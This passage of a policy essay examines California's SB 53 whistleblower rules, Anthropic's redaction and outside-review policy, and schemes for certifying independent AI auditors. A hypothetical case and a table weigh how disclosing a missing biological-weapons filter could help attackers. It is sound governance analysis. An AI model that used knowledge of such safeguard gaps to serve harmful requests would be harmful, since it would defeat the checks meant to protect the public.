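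If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The officer who receives reports also uses judgement to interpret the policy, so an employee and the officer may disagree about whether a deviation occurred.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

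If the company punishes such an employee, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, tell the person who made a report each month what they have done about it, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

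Critics think these protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who accidentally discovers a disabled filter may not hold a qualifying job, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. SB 53's special protections exclude contractors, even though contractors were the people using Claude without its biological filters.

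Because a developer can rewrite its framework, employees are less well protected when they report a dangerous decision the company made openly than when they report a secret departure from the framework. An employee who reports a secret departure is reporting a violation. But if the company has lawfully removed the safeguard from its framework, the employee has to show reasonable cause to believe that its absence poses a specific and substantial danger. The same may be true if the company breaks only a voluntary policy.

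The public may hear very little about this. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The attorney general will publish an annual summary from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, combined figures.

### What a company should keep secret

Full disclosure can attract attackers, so the hypothetical company with no biological-weapons filter on its service for programmers should publish some facts immediately and withhold others until it has restored the filter.

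| Detail | Use to the public | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is missing, and since when | People can demand a correction | Some, since it may prompt a search for the gap |
| Who approved the omission, and why | People can judge the decision | Very little |
| Which service lacks the filter | Customers and researchers can check | Shows where to send requests |
| Example requests that get through | Specialists can judge how serious the gap is | Can work as instructions |
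| When the filter will return | People can hold the company to the date | Shows how long the opportunity will last |

A regulator or an outside reviewer can see all five at once, as long as they keep the details secure. Software researchers do much the same when they report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing.

SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But nobody outside the company has to agree that a redaction was necessary, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give a state official the right to inspect the full text. Trade secrecy is the ground most open to abuse, because a company may want to hide a weak safeguard for commercial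 reasons unrelated to stopping attackers.

Anthropic's policy also allows redactions for intellectual property and privacy. The company says it will disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, which makes it harder for executives to use redactions to hide something important.

An outside reviewer must see the full report only if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. A heavily redacted report about biological weapons might therefore get no outside review if the models fell below the research threshold and the trust didn't ask for one.

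When there is a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It can withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including a view on whether the public redactions were reasonable. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These are strong terms, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report already. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, which would give them the reviewer's objections in time to act on them.

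### What California can verify

SB 53 relies on public bodies to verify what developers tell them about their risks and safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of the law, Ziosi and co-authors write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity and get enough information about serious incidents. They leave the state to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which will also determine how much an auditor can check.

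California currently relies heavily on companies' own accounts. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An official who reads that a safeguard worked has no ready way to check that claim.

California took a step towards independent checks in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors who assess compliance with state AI laws will have to register, and those with proven expertise can apply for a state credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws don't require developers to hire these auditors. But if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider whether its developer had an audit under SB 813, which gives developers some reason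 to get one.

Governor Gavin Newsom then asked a panel of experts for stronger measures. One idea under consideration was to station auditors inside the companies' laboratories, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November the panel recommended mandatory independent testing against minimum state standards throughout training, development and deployment. The panel also proposed protecting contractors and former employees who report problems. These recommendations still need legislation.

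Independent expertise is scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Tino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Such moves show how often the companies, their critics and the state draw on the same small group, though they don't prove bias. AB 1405 bars auditing firms from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same work at the developer in the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

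Payment also puts pressure on auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they get more work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggested licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lose their independence, and considering whether state officials should choose the auditor for each evaluation.

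An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, supports that last idea. Esther Duflo and colleagues compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. The researchers also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings and later rewarded accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much random assignment alone would achieve. Rechecking a smokestack is also much simpler than rechecking an AI safeguard, so California might need to pay a second team of experts to repeat some of the first team's tests.
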